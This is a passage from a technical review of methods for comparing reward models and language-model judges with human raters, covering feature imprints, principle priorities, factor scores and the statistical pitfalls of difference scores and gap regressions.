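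Revel and colleagues attribute part of the resistance to noise. When they read pairs themselves, they often could not tell which response was better, and the rewards within a pair tended to be close. Mismatches were also more common when the rejected response had desirable features or the chosen one had undesirable ones. The last finding adds little to the imprints, because a model that rewards harmlessness will usually disagree with a rater who picks the harmful response.

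### Alignment robustness and altered responses

To measure alignment robustness, Revel and colleagues took a random 1% of the pairs and told Mistral 7B, a small language model, to reword them by changing only vocabulary and grammar while keeping the meaning. They relabelled the new versions for five features and focused on responses whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. The reward model's accuracy on the reworded pairs was 71%, 3 points lower than before.

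They then tested which label changes predicted new mismatches. Only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. A new mismatch was more likely when the chosen response became less positive or the rejected one more positive, but each change raised the odds by only 10% to 13%, so most of the new mismatches must have had another cause.

*RATE* (2024) points out that a language model asked to change one attribute of a text usually changes others as well, which can distort the measured effect of that attribute. Suppose a more positive tone adds 0.3 to a reward, but the rewriter's plainer wording subtracts 0.5. Comparing the original with the positive rewrite then gives −0.2, which has the wrong sign. *RATE* therefore has the language model rewrite the positive version back to the original tone, and compares the two rewrites. If both have the plainer wording, its effect cancels out and the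 difference is the correct 0.3.

Altered responses can also provide the comparison with human preferences that SEAL lacks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) pairs each response with a version that has more of one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. It then compares people's and models' preferences on the same pairs. If people favour the longer version in 40% of pairs and a model favours it in 70%, the model overvalues length, provided that the alteration changed nothing else. However, artificially padded or vague responses may differ from the long or vague responses that language models normally write.

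### Conflicts between principles

Buyl and colleagues used principles instead of descriptive features. They call the freedom to decide what counts as a better response "discretion", by analogy with judges applying the law. Their 21 principles come from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered users' views on how AI should behave. They used 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

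For every pair and every principle, GPT-4o stated which response followed the principle better, or that neither clearly did. These answers sort the pairs into three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one response and some the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

Conflicts made up 15% to 20% of the pairs. Arbitrariness, the measure for consensus pairs, is the share in which a rater or model picks the response that the principles count against. The raters' arbitrariness was 28.9% on HH-RLHF and 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The name is harsh, since a rater may have had a good reason outside the 21 principles, such as one response being clearer. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the roughly 30% of choices on which GPT-4-turbo disagreed with the raters in SEAL, although SEAL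 used a different model and list. Both figures could largely reflect noise in the raters' choices.

Conflicts between principles show which ones a rater or model puts first. Buyl and colleagues counted how often each principle won against each of the others, then gave each a priority weight by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to principles instead of responses.

Suppose a rater's choices follow "avoid harm" over "be helpful" in 80% of conflicts, and "be helpful" over "be obedient" in 60%. The weights for "avoid harm" and "be helpful" then differ by ln 4, or 1.39, and those for "be helpful" and "be obedient" differ by ln 1.5, or 0.41. The formula predicts that "avoid harm" will beat "be obedient" in 86% of conflicts. If the actual share is different, the fitted weights are a compromise, and pairs of principles that conflict often influence them more. Raters on HH-RLHF gave the most weight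 to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" came near the bottom, as expected for data about avoiding harm.

The final step is to rank the principles by weight and calculate the share of principle pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. This share, called the discretion discrepancy, is about 50% for unrelated rankings.

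| | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy with raters, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy with raters, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 22% | 14% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B reward model | 23% | 21% | 16% |
| Most downloaded reward model | 21% | 28% | 36% |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 67% | 71% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 53% | 16% |

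The most downloaded reward model for HH-RLHF is the later OpenAssistant model from SEAL. Its discrepancy may be higher than the other two reward models' because it was also trained on other datasets. The discrepancies on HH-RLHF have standard errors of 4 to 7 points, so the difference between the Llama and Mistral reward models could be due to chance. These two models also had almost the same accuracy, 75.3% and 75.0%.

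The fine-tuned Llama model tended to reverse the raters' priorities. But it also chose against the consensus in two thirds of cases, which is worse than chance. It may have had trouble with the answer format, in which case its 71% is weak evidence of its priorities.

PKU-SafeRLHF records which response its raters generally preferred, which they judged more helpful and which they judged safer. The priorities behind the helpfulness choices had a discrepancy of 26% with those behind the general preference, and those behind the safety choices had a discrepancy of 32%. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek were therefore at least as close to the general preference as the raters' own choices about helpfulness or safety were.

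The discrepancy ignores the size of the weights. Two principles with almost equal weights can swap places by chance, and this counts as much as a swap between the most and least important principles. The HH-RLHF test set has roughly 350 to 470 conflicting response pairs for ordering 210 pairs of principles. One response pair can provide evidence on several pairs of principles, but some combinations of principles rarely or never conflict.

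A low discrepancy is also weak evidence that principles explain anyone's choices. If a model chose the same response as the raters in every pair, its fitted priorities would be identical to theirs even if GPT-4o had assigned the principles at random. Reward models that match most of the raters' choices will therefore tend to have priorities similar to the raters'. A high discrepancy is more informative when the model agrees with the raters on most pairs, because it suggests that the disagreements are concentrated on particular principles.

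### GPT-4o as judge of the principles

GPT-4o's arbitrariness was below 1% on both datasets, by far the lowest measured. Buyl and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o also having judged which response each principle favoured. The consensus was among GPT-4o's own judgements, so the low figure reflects its consistency with itself.

This circularity affects the other results too. Suppose GPT-4o mistakes polite evasions for responses that avoid harm, and also prefers them when asked which response is better. Its choices will then look principled, while the choices of a rater who recognises the evasions and picks the other responses will look arbitrary. A model that shares GPT-4o's mistake will score better than one that doesn't. Claude's 9% and DeepSeek's 16% therefore partly measure how much these models differ from GPT-4o.

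The discrepancies are less directly circular because they compare a model's priorities with the raters', but both sets of priorities depend on GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o applies "respect human rights" too broadly, every weight fitted for that principle reflects GPT-4o's interpretation of it.

To guard against one kind of error, Buyl and colleagues presented the responses in both orders and excluded cases in which the order changed the verdict (0.7% on HH-RLHF and 3% on PKU-SafeRLHF). This can't detect a misreading that occurs in both orders. They acknowledge that GPT-4o's role may create a feedback loop, and that even judging a single principle can require discretion. A direct test would have people, or models from other companies, label a sample of the pairs to see whether the priorities change.

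### Judging and writing in PROFILE

SEAL and the discretion measures evaluate models only as judges of finished responses. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Factor-Level Preference to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, also examined what models write. Their framework, PROFILE, calculates a factor score for each feature:

factor score = (pairs in which the preferred response has more of the feature − pairs in which it has less) / all pairs.

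In PROFILE, if the preferred response is longer in 60% of pairs, shorter in 30% and equally long in 10%, the factor score for length is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. PROFILE calculates these scores for both people and models, ranks the features by score, and compares the two rankings with Kendall's tau. SEAL has no equivalent scores for people.

To obtain a model's preferences as a judge, Oh and colleagues showed it pairs of responses that raters had already judged. To obtain its preferences as a writer, they asked it to write five responses, one deserving each score from 1 to 5, and assumed that it preferred the ones with higher target scores. The next table gives the results for ten features of Reddit post summaries.

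| Model | Tau with raters, writing | Tau with raters, judging | Agreement with raters, judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.78 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.73 | 71% |
| Tulu 2.5, 70B reward model | 0.11 | 0.64 | 52% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.20 | 0.24 | 53% |

Ten features form 45 pairs, and GPT-4o ranked the two features in the same order as the raters in 41 pairs when it judged summaries and in 26 when it wrote them. Much of the difference comes from length, which had a factor score of 0.26 for the raters, 0.39 for GPT-4o as a judge and 0.98 for GPT-4o as a writer. The last score means that almost every summary with a higher target score was longer. The raters cared most about whether a summary matched the post's intent and formality.

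The study also covered answers to questions from academics and answers based on web documents. Models matched the raters' priorities more closely when judging than when writing in 19 of the 22 comparisons reported. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 on the web-based answers and Mixtral on both question-answering tasks. On the web-based answers, Mixtral's tau was 0.78 when writing and −0.20 when judging.

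The study's design may explain part of the gap. The models judged the same pairs as the raters, so a model that made similar choices would automatically get similar factor scores. When the models wrote, however, they produced new texts, whose features could vary together in different ways. Asking for five levels of quality may also have encouraged the models to use length as an easy way to make the levels different.

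Oh and colleagues tested the assumption about target scores in two ways. For two open models, summaries with higher targets also had higher log probabilities. The correlations averaged 0.975 and 0.82, though each came from only five summaries. Summaries written without a target score were most similar to those with a target of 5. This suggests that the highest target produces something close to a model's normal writing, but it is not evidence that the differences between lower targets reflect the model's preferences.

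People also liked the summaries more than the tau values suggest. In a separate test with 30 posts, the majority of three raters favoured GPT-4o's higher-target summary in 72% of pairs. They favoured Llama's in 76%, although its tau was only 0.11. Oh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that overall choices can hide a mismatch in priorities. It could also mean that the mismatch often does little harm, because a longer summary can include more of what readers want.

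Ranking the features also hides differences in strength. Tulu agreed with the raters on barely half of the pairs but had a tau of 0.64. Its factor score for matching the post's intent was 0.19, compared with 0.60 for the raters, so it ranked the features roughly as the raters did, but its preferences depended on them less. Models could declare ties, which lowers factor scores and may have lowered agreement as well.

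The researchers then used the models' judgements to improve their writing. When they trained Tulu on summaries that it had ranked itself, its tau as a writer rose from 0.11 to 0.16. With ten features, reordering a single pair would produce this rise, so it is weak evidence of improvement. Feedback from GPT-4o had a larger effect. When GPT-4o revised summaries using its own written feedback, the features that increased most tended to be those that raters valued (tau of 0.45). When it revised the same summaries without feedback, tau was −0.07.

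### Features missing from the list

Neither SEAL's 19 features nor the 21 principles of Buyl and colleagues include length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with people's ratings, even though the survey had not asked participants about it. Which model wrote a response and where it appeared explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding only features that represented the survey's questions raised this to 22.6%. Adding only features the survey had not covered, including length, raised it to 23.1%, and adding both sets raised it to 25.6%.

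When researchers leave a feature out of the regression, the features they include can absorb its effect. Suppose a reward model adds a point to the longer response in each pair and gives no reward for eloquence. If the more eloquent response is also the longer one in 80% of pairs, and the shorter one in the other 20%, a regression without length gives eloquence an imprint of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. A developer who then trained the model to ignore eloquence would be correcting the wrong feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies flattery of the user and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be correlated with length.

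The influence of response length varies between datasets. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which always preferring the longer response matched about 57% of human choices in two large datasets. But *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length alone had little influence in its data, where chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

The same problem affects principles. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé and get a job as a lawyer. The rater preferred a response that asked whether the résumé was bad because the user hadn't done the things it claimed. The rejected response offered to help fix the résumé. None of the 21 principles concerns dishonesty. GPT-4o judged that the preferred response was better at avoiding professional advice and prioritising the common good, so the measure attributed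 the rater's choice to these principles, although it was probably about lying.

PROFILE does include length, but each of its factor scores measures a single feature without accounting for the others, so the scores don't show which of several related features matters. Longer summaries contain more facts, so a preference for facts alone would also produce a positive factor score for length. SEAL's regression can separate the two if both are on its list of features, but its imprints, unlike factor scores, can therefore change when researchers add or remove a feature.

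Even a good list of features may explain few individual choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* used feature weights from the first turn of conversations to predict which of two later responses from the same model a participant would prefer. The predictions were correct for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The weights also depended on the request. Length mattered more after long prompts and in conversations about controversial topics, so a single weight per feature is an average over different situations.

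### Errors in machine labels

The labels for a listed feature can be unreliable. Revel and colleagues had two small language models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, relabel 1% of their data. The labels largely agreed with GPT-4-turbo's on harmlessness and coherence, and somewhat less on helpfulness. On sentiment and eloquence, some sets of labels were uncorrelated. The small models may have been worse at the task. But sentiment was the only feature with a significant effect in the robustness test, so that result depends heavily on the choice of labelling model.

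One of SEAL's features, the quality of the user's vocabulary, happens to test how consistently GPT-4-turbo labels text. Both responses in a pair follow the same user messages, so the label should never differ within a pair and the feature should have no measurable imprint. Its imprint was 0.21, probably because GPT-4-turbo gave some identical messages different labels depending on the response that followed.

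Random labelling errors most distort the measured imprints of features that rarely differ within a pair. Suppose the true labels differ in 5% of pairs, and the labelling model mislabels 2% of responses. The recorded labels then differ in about 8.5% of pairs, but almost half of these differences are errors. A true imprint of 2 would be measured as about 1.1. Features with small measured imprints may therefore matter more than they seem to, especially rare ones such as breaking privacy.

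Oh and colleagues compared samples of GPT-4o's labels with human judgements. GPT-4o was right about intent in 43 of 50 summaries and about formality in 46. In many of the errors, it marked a summary as having the wrong intent or formality when the real problem was a factual mistake, so these features partly measure accuracy. Its misinformation labels for individual statements were only 70% accurate.

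GPT-4o, which PROFILE also evaluated, had the highest tau as a judge of summaries. This could reflect agreement with its own labels, as it did in the arbitrariness results. The factor scores provide some evidence against this, because Gemini's and Llama's choices, like GPT-4o's, followed the intent and formality labels more closely than the raters' choices did. GPT-4o scored 0.63 for intent and 0.77 for formality, Gemini 0.68 for both, and Llama 0.65 and 0.72, compared with 0.60 and 0.59 for the raters. Self-agreement can't explain Gemini's and Llama's scores, although all three models may misread summaries in similar ways.

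## Why difference scores mislead

Besides averaging the gaps between a model's scores and the raters', researchers treat the gap on each response as a measurement. For example, they read the responses with the largest gaps or test which properties predict a gap. Each of these gaps is a difference score, the model's score minus the raters'. It contains the noise of both scores and is correlated with each of them by construction, so it can be much less informative than the scores themselves.

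### Better agreement, noisier gaps

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not measurement noise. Let ρ_m and ρ_h be the reliabilities of the model's and the raters' scores. If the errors in the two are independent, the reliability of the gap is

(ρ_m × s_m² + ρ_h × s_h² − 2 × r × s_m × s_h) / (s_m² + s_h² − 2 × r × s_m × s_h).

The denominator is the variance of the gap. The numerator is the same expression with the noise taken out of each variance. The term containing r stays as it was, because independent errors add nothing to the covariance. When the two sets of scores vary equally, the formula becomes

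reliability of the gap = (average reliability − r) / (1 − r).

Suppose the raters' averages have a reliability of 0.70 and the model's scores 0.95, and both are scaled to a variance of 1. The raters then contribute 0.30 of noise variance and the model 0.05.

| Correlation between model and raters | Variance of the gap | Noise in the gap | Reliability of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
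| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The noise is the same in every row, so as the model agrees more with the raters, less real disagreement remains and noise makes up more of each gap. A developer who raises the correlation from 0.60 to 0.75 and then reads the responses with the largest gaps to see what is still wrong will mostly find responses that this panel happened to score unusually high or low. If a new panel and a new run of the model scored the same responses, the old and new gaps would correlate at only about 0.30.

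Adding raters helps, but high reliability can require many of them. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected human judgements of meaning, estimated that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item out of context and 25 to 29 in context. In the third row of the table, raising the raters' reliability from 0.70 to 0.90 would improve the reliability of the gap only from 0.30 to 0.50, because the observed correlation would also rise, to about 0.85.

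The model's scores can be noisy too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models scored the same responses 50 times. The reliability of a single score was 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini. If the raters' scores had a reliability of 0.70 and correlated at 0.50 with GPT-4o-mini's, the gaps between them would have a reliability of 0.28. The model's noise is easier to remove, since averaging ten runs would raise its reliability from 0.58 to about 0.93.

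### Noise inflates absolute and squared gaps

Errors in the ratings cancel in a mean signed gap, but they accumulate once researchers square the gaps or take absolute values. If k raters score a response and their individual errors have variance τ², the expected squared gap is

(model's score − true average)² + τ² / k,

where the true average is the score that the whole population of raters would give. A perfect model therefore has an expected squared gap of 1 against a single rater with an error variance of 1, and 0.2 against the mean of five such raters.

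An error variance of 1 is realistic. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated on a five-point scale how safe places looked in photographs. Ratings of the same photograph had a standard deviation of about 1, and two raters differed by 1.17 points on average. Half of the photographs had five ratings or fewer.

Rater noise can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model has a true mean squared gap of 0.3 and is tested against single raters, while another has a true gap of 0.9 and is tested against the mean of five raters. If each rater's noise is independent with variance 1, the measured gaps would be 1.3 and 1.1, and the worse model would look better.

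Researchers can correct the squared gap if they have repeated ratings:

corrected mean squared gap = average over responses of [(m_i − h_i)² − v_i / k],

where v_i is the variance of the k ratings of response i, calculated by dividing by k − 1. Say that two raters score a response 3 and 5, so their mean is 4, v is 2 and the correction is 1. A model that scores the response 5 gets a corrected gap of 0, while a model that scores it 4 gets −1. Negative values for single responses are normal. Replacing them with zero before averaging would bring back part of the inflation, because it removes the low values and keeps the high ones.

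Estimating rater error requires two or more independent ratings for at least some responses, since a single rating contains no information about its own error. If the model's scores vary between runs, its error variance must also be estimated, using repeated runs. The correction can't remove errors that raters share, such as the tendency of PluriHarms's less consistent raters to give lower harm scores. It also treats differences of opinion as noise, which is appropriate only if the target is average opinion. If a model is meant to predict each person's rating, those differences are part of what it should predict.

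The absolute gap has no equally simple correction, because how much noise inflates it depends on the true gap. With normally distributed errors and a single rater, a true gap of 0 is measured as 0.80 on average, a gap of 1 as 1.17, and a gap of 2 as 2.02. Noise therefore inflates the gap most for the best models and makes good and mediocre models look more alike.

Rating noise also distorts the split into level, spread and pattern. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) gives the variance of the mean of k ratings as the variance of the true scores plus τ²/k, where τ² is the noise variance of a single rating. If both variances are 1 and each response has one rating, a model that matches the true scores exactly will appear to have a spread gap of 0.17 and a pattern gap of 0.83. A developer might then widen the model's scores to match the spread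 of the ratings, even though half of the ratings' variance is noise.

### Gaps correlate with their own parts

The human score is part of the gap, with a minus sign, so the two are usually negatively correlated. The correlation is

(r × s_m − s_h) / √(s_m² + s_h² − 2 × r × s_m × s_h),

which simplifies to −√((1 − r)/2) when the two sets of scores vary equally. At r = 0.6, it is −0.45. Model B in the running example has exactly this correlation with the raters and the same spread. Its gaps are +1, −1, +1 and −1, and they correlate at −0.45 with the raters' scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6. They also correlate at +0.45 with Model B's own scores. One researcher could report that Model B undervalues the responses people like best, and another that people undervalue the responses Model B likes best. Both would be describing the same imperfect correlation.

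Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, demonstrated the problem using blood pressure readings from the finger and arm of 200 people. The difference, finger minus arm, had statistically significant correlations with both the arm reading (−0.14) and the finger reading (+0.44). Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derived the same formula for clinical trials. In these trials, patients with the highest blood pressure at the start tend to show the largest falls even if the treatment does nothing, a correlation that Clifton and Clifton call purely a statistical artefact.

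The spread of the model's scores matters as much as the model's agreement with the raters. The correlation between model and raters is 0.6 throughout the table.

| Model's spread relative to the raters' | Correlation of the gap with the raters' score | Correlation of the gap with the model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| 2 | +0.12 | +0.87 |

The model in the first row has the spread that minimises squared error under Cronbach's rule, but its gaps look the most biased against highly rated responses. Widening its scores to correct this apparent bias would make the predictions worse.

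Zero is therefore the wrong null value for testing such a correlation. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (2022), which concerns patients' recovery, points out that when two unrelated scores have equal variances, the change correlates at −0.71 with the starting score, so the appropriate null value is −0.71. It argues for comparing the two variances directly. Bland and Altman instead plot the difference against the average of the two measurements, which removes the built-in correlation when the variances are equal. In their data, the correlation with the average was 0.17, a weak sign that the difference grew with blood pressure. Neither method is perfect for comparing models with people, because noise in the ratings also raises the raters' variance.

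### Errors in metaphor ratings

In *Can GPT replace human raters?*, Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025) had three GPT models rate 687 Italian and English metaphors on properties such as familiarity and imageability (how easily an expression brings a picture to mind). In an exploratory analysis, they tested whether the human rating predicted the absolute error of the machine rating, a difference score that includes the human rating itself. For every extra point in the human rating, the error rose by 0.37 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4o-mini.

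Mangiaterra and colleagues suggest that the models separate literal from figurative language too rigidly and so give low ratings to conventional metaphors that people accept as ordinary speech. They advise researchers who use machine ratings to prefer unconventional metaphors.

The slopes can't establish this explanation, because the human rating is on both sides of the regression. Suppose raters give four metaphors a 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a program gives every metaphor a 3. The absolute errors are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a slope of +1. A program that always answers 6 has a slope of −1, and one that always answers 4.5 has a slope of 0. None of these programs distinguishes between the metaphors, and the slope reflects only whether they answer low, high or in the middle.

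The same applies to a model that has learned something. If its ratings vary as much as the raters', correlate with them at 0.63 and are too low for nearly every metaphor, the slope will be 1 − 0.63, or 0.37. Adding the same number of points to every rating, enough to make nearly all of them too high, would change the slope to −0.37 without changing how the model rates conventional metaphors relative to others. Noise in the human ratings also affects the slope, because some metaphors have high averages partly by luck, and the same luck enlarges their errors.

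The slopes also don't track the models' agreement with people. GPT-4o-mini had the flattest slope, but GPT-4o correlated more strongly with the human ratings of familiarity, at 0.61 against 0.56 in English and 0.65 against 0.42 in Italian.

The regression does show that, in these data, uncorrected ratings from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were further from people's ratings for metaphors that people rated highly. That could matter to someone planning to use the models' ratings as they are. But if the cause is a difference in level, adding a constant would correct it, and there would be no need to avoid conventional metaphors.

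The dataset could provide a better test of the explanation, because it also includes literal sentences rated for familiarity. If the models rate metaphors lower than literal sentences that people found equally familiar, they probably do distinguish too sharply between the two. If they rate both too low by the same amount, they just give lower familiarity ratings overall than people do. The study's other main results don't depend on difference scores. For instance, GPT-4o's familiarity ratings were about as good as human ratings at predicting how quickly people decided whether a metaphor made sense.

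### The defence of difference scores

Much of the defence of difference scores comes from research on change, where psychologists subtract a score before treatment from a score after it. In 1975, Overall and Woodward argued that a significance test on differences can be powerful even when their reliability is zero. This became known as a paradox, but Model A shows how it can happen. Its true gap is +1 on every response. If measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, all the variation between its gaps is noise, and their reliability is zero. Yet the average gap over 100 responses has a standard error of only 0.05, so a test would easily detect a gap of 1.

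*Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (Zimmerman, Williams and Zumbo, 1993) explains that reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to noise, whereas the power of a test depends on the total variance. *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys* (Williams and Zimmerman, 1996) adds that this isn't unique to differences. If six people all have a true score of 100 and their measured scores contain only tiny errors, the scores are extremely precise but have a reliability of zero, because there are no real differences to detect. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives a related example for language models that score responses. A reliability coefficient of 0.52 mostly reflects which responses were in the test, and a scorer that made no errors would get the same value.

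Noise still matters despite the paradox. Humphreys and Drasgow, in *Paradoxes, contradictions, and illusions*, replied that a powerful test on differences requires reliable measurement. Overall (1989), in *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve*, had already agreed that the reliability of the original scores matters, and dismissed only the further loss of reliability from subtracting them. For randomised experiments, Overall preferred a regression that adjusts for the starting score, and reserved simple differences mainly for comparing groups that differed at the start.

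A separate line of defence disputes that differences are usually unreliable. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, object that textbooks vary the reliability of the two scores while holding their observed correlation fixed, although noise lowers that correlation. If both scores have reliability ρ and equal variances, and their true values correlate at t, the formula becomes

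reliability of the difference = ρ × (1 − t) / (1 − ρ × t).

When ρ is 0.85 and t is 0.5, the difference has a respectable reliability of 0.74. When both are 0.9, its reliability is only 0.47. Defenders of difference scores conclude that researchers should calculate the reliability for their own data instead of rejecting all differences in advance. This is sound advice, but the reliability tends to be lowest for good models, because their scores correlate highly with the raters' true averages.

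Williams and Zimmerman also note that the textbook assumption of equal variances tends to be the least favourable to the reliability of difference scores. In the example with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.95 and a correlation of 0.60, the reliability of the gap would rise from 0.56 to 0.81 if the model's scores had twice the standard deviation of the raters'. But that gap would also correlate at 0.87 with the model's own score (see the earlier table). It is more reliable because it mostly reflects the model's score, which makes it a poorer measure of disagreement.

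The defence of difference scores is most convincing for averages. In Bland and Altman's data, the finger readings were 4.3 units higher than the arm readings on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3 to 6.3. For 95% of individuals, the difference could be anywhere from −24 to +33. The average is precise enough to correct a bias, but a single difference is nearly useless. *Review of issues about classical change scores* (2018) argues that much of the case against change scores confuses levels of analysis like these.

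Averaging doesn't guarantee reliable comparisons between groups, however. *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data* (Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough, 2025) analysed the gains of 1,517 students in 32 school districts and found that reliability was highest for individual students and lowest for district averages. The same could happen on a leaderboard of models with nearly equal average gaps, where a new sample of responses could change the order even if each average is precise. The paper cites testing standards that require researchers to report the reliability of differences whenever people interpret and act on them.

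### Edwards's replies

Jeffrey Edwards, a management researcher and prominent critic of difference scores, accepts part of this defence. In *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores* (1994), he replied to Tisak and Smith, who had argued that differences are not inherently unreliable. Edwards agreed that reliability is an empirical question, but argued that the two scores are commonly positively correlated and only modestly reliable, which makes their difference less reliable. Even when a difference is reliable enough, its two components will almost certainly be more reliable, and researchers could analyse those instead.

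Adding up the many gaps in a value profile can produce a reliable total even when each gap is less reliable. In Edwards's example, ten squared differences each have a reliability of 0.50 and correlate only weakly with one another, and their sum has a reliability of 0.74. Edwards, however, questioned what such a sum measures when the items have little in common. A total distance over 56 values, as in *ValueCompass*, may be repeatable, but it combines disagreements about national security with disagreements about creativity.

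In *Ten Difference Score Myths*, Edwards (2001) argued that low reliability is not the only problem with difference scores. Noise weakens correlations, but a difference score can also correlate with an outcome merely because one of its components does. Edwards therefore counted as a myth the idea that difference scores give conservative tests, so that any effect they show must be real. For example, studies had attributed job satisfaction to the difference between people's experiences and their expectations, until analyses that separated the two found that satisfaction depended on experiences regardless of expectations.

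Asking people to report the difference themselves does not solve this. For example, a survey might ask users how far an assistant's values are from their own, without measuring either set of values. Edwards reanalysed a study in which people reported how much of 13 job attributes they had, how much they wanted, and how large the discrepancy was. If people had subtracted one amount from the other, the two amounts would have had equal and opposite effects on the reported discrepancies and explained nearly all the variation in them. The effects were opposite and similar in size for only 5 of the 13 attributes, and the two amounts explained a median of 28% of the variation.

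Sorting gaps into "too high", "accurate" and "too low" doesn't help either, because it still subtracts one score from the other and then rounds the result. Edwards cites earlier calculations by Peters and Van Voorhis and by Cohen, which imply that dividing normally distributed differences into three equal groups loses about 26% of the variance they could explain. This reduces statistical power roughly as much as discarding about 28% of the sample.

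Tisak and Smith had also claimed that a difference represents a concept distinct from the two scores. Edwards replied that anyone who knows both scores can calculate the difference, but can't recover the scores from the difference alone. A difference of zero could mean that the raters and the model both gave a response 2 or that both gave it 6. Researchers need both scores to test whether only the distance between them matters.

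Edwards even denied that there was a real debate. That seems right for the studies Edwards was criticizing, which use difference scores to explain something else. It doesn't refute Overall and Woodward, who were testing whether an average difference was zero, because subtracting loses nothing that test needs.

### When to subtract

A signed difference is the right way to estimate average bias on a shared scale. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used it to check whether a language model acting as judge favoured one company's models. The judge scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The 0.18-point difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but a small bias is still possible. On two of the three tasks, the judge's scores correlated with the human averages at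 less than 0.2, so differences on single pieces of work would have meant little, but the averages could still be compared.

An absolute or squared difference is appropriate when the size of the error matters most, whatever its cause. A school that replaces human graders with a model, for example, needs to know how many points a student's mark is likely to be off. It should subtract the noise variance of the human marks from the mean squared difference. The result measures the model's accuracy but does not explain its errors.

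Subtraction is also useful within each source, before comparing the two, as when it removes the arbitrary constant from reward scores. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) used a similar approach on pairs of tweets that differed only in spelling, such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow". People and language models rated how formal and careful each version seemed and how old its writer was. GPT-5's average ratings had a correlation of 0.845 with people's. When the researchers subtracted one version's rating from the other's, separately for people and for GPT-5, the two sets of differences had a correlation of only 0.524. A simple baseline scored 0.717 on the raw ratings and −0.059 on the differences, so the raw correlation was misleading here.

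## Agreement as a predictor: polynomial regression

Researchers sometimes measure agreement because they expect it to affect something else. A developer might suspect that users are less satisfied with responses on which the reward model and the raters disagree, or that training helps less on prompts where they disagree. Calculating the gap between the two scores for each response and finding that it predicts the outcome would not be enough to confirm this. As in the earlier example of job satisfaction and expectations, the gap can predict the outcome simply because one of the two scores does.

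### What a gap predictor assumes

Let H be the raters' score for a response, M the model's score and Z the outcome, such as the satisfaction of the user who received the response. A regression on the signed gap fits

Z = b0 + c(M − H) + error,

which is the same as

Z = b0 + cM − cH + error.

The two scores therefore get equal and opposite effects, whatever the data look like. Edwards, in *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology*, treats this constraint as a hypothesis that researchers should test, which they can do by giving M and H separate coefficients and checking whether these are equal and opposite.

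Suppose satisfaction is 0.5 × H and the model's score, M, has no effect. A regression with separate terms for H and M would give coefficients of 0.5 and 0. If the two scores have equal variance, a regression on the gap, M − H, instead gives a coefficient of −0.25, which is half the difference between the effect of M and the effect of H. A developer might conclude that users lose a quarter of a point of satisfaction for every point by which the model overrates a response, and retrain the model to close the gap, which would not change satisfaction.

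The false effect depends on the spread of the model's scores, because the gap's correlation with the raters' score does too. If the model's and raters' scores correlate at 0.6, the gap's coefficient is −0.5 when the model has 0.6 times the raters' spread and about +0.04 when it has twice their spread.

Squaring the gap does not solve the problem. Suppose both scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the model scores responses one point too high on average. The squared gap then has a correlation of −0.38 with satisfaction, again only because satisfaction depends on H. Responses that raters scored low tend to have the largest gaps and the least satisfied users.

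### The full equation and its constraints

Multiplying out a squared gap shows what it assumes:

c(M − H)² = cH² − 2cHM + cM².

The full equation gives each of these terms its own coefficient and adds the two scores themselves:

Z = b0 + b1H + b2M + b3H² + b4HM + b5M² + error.

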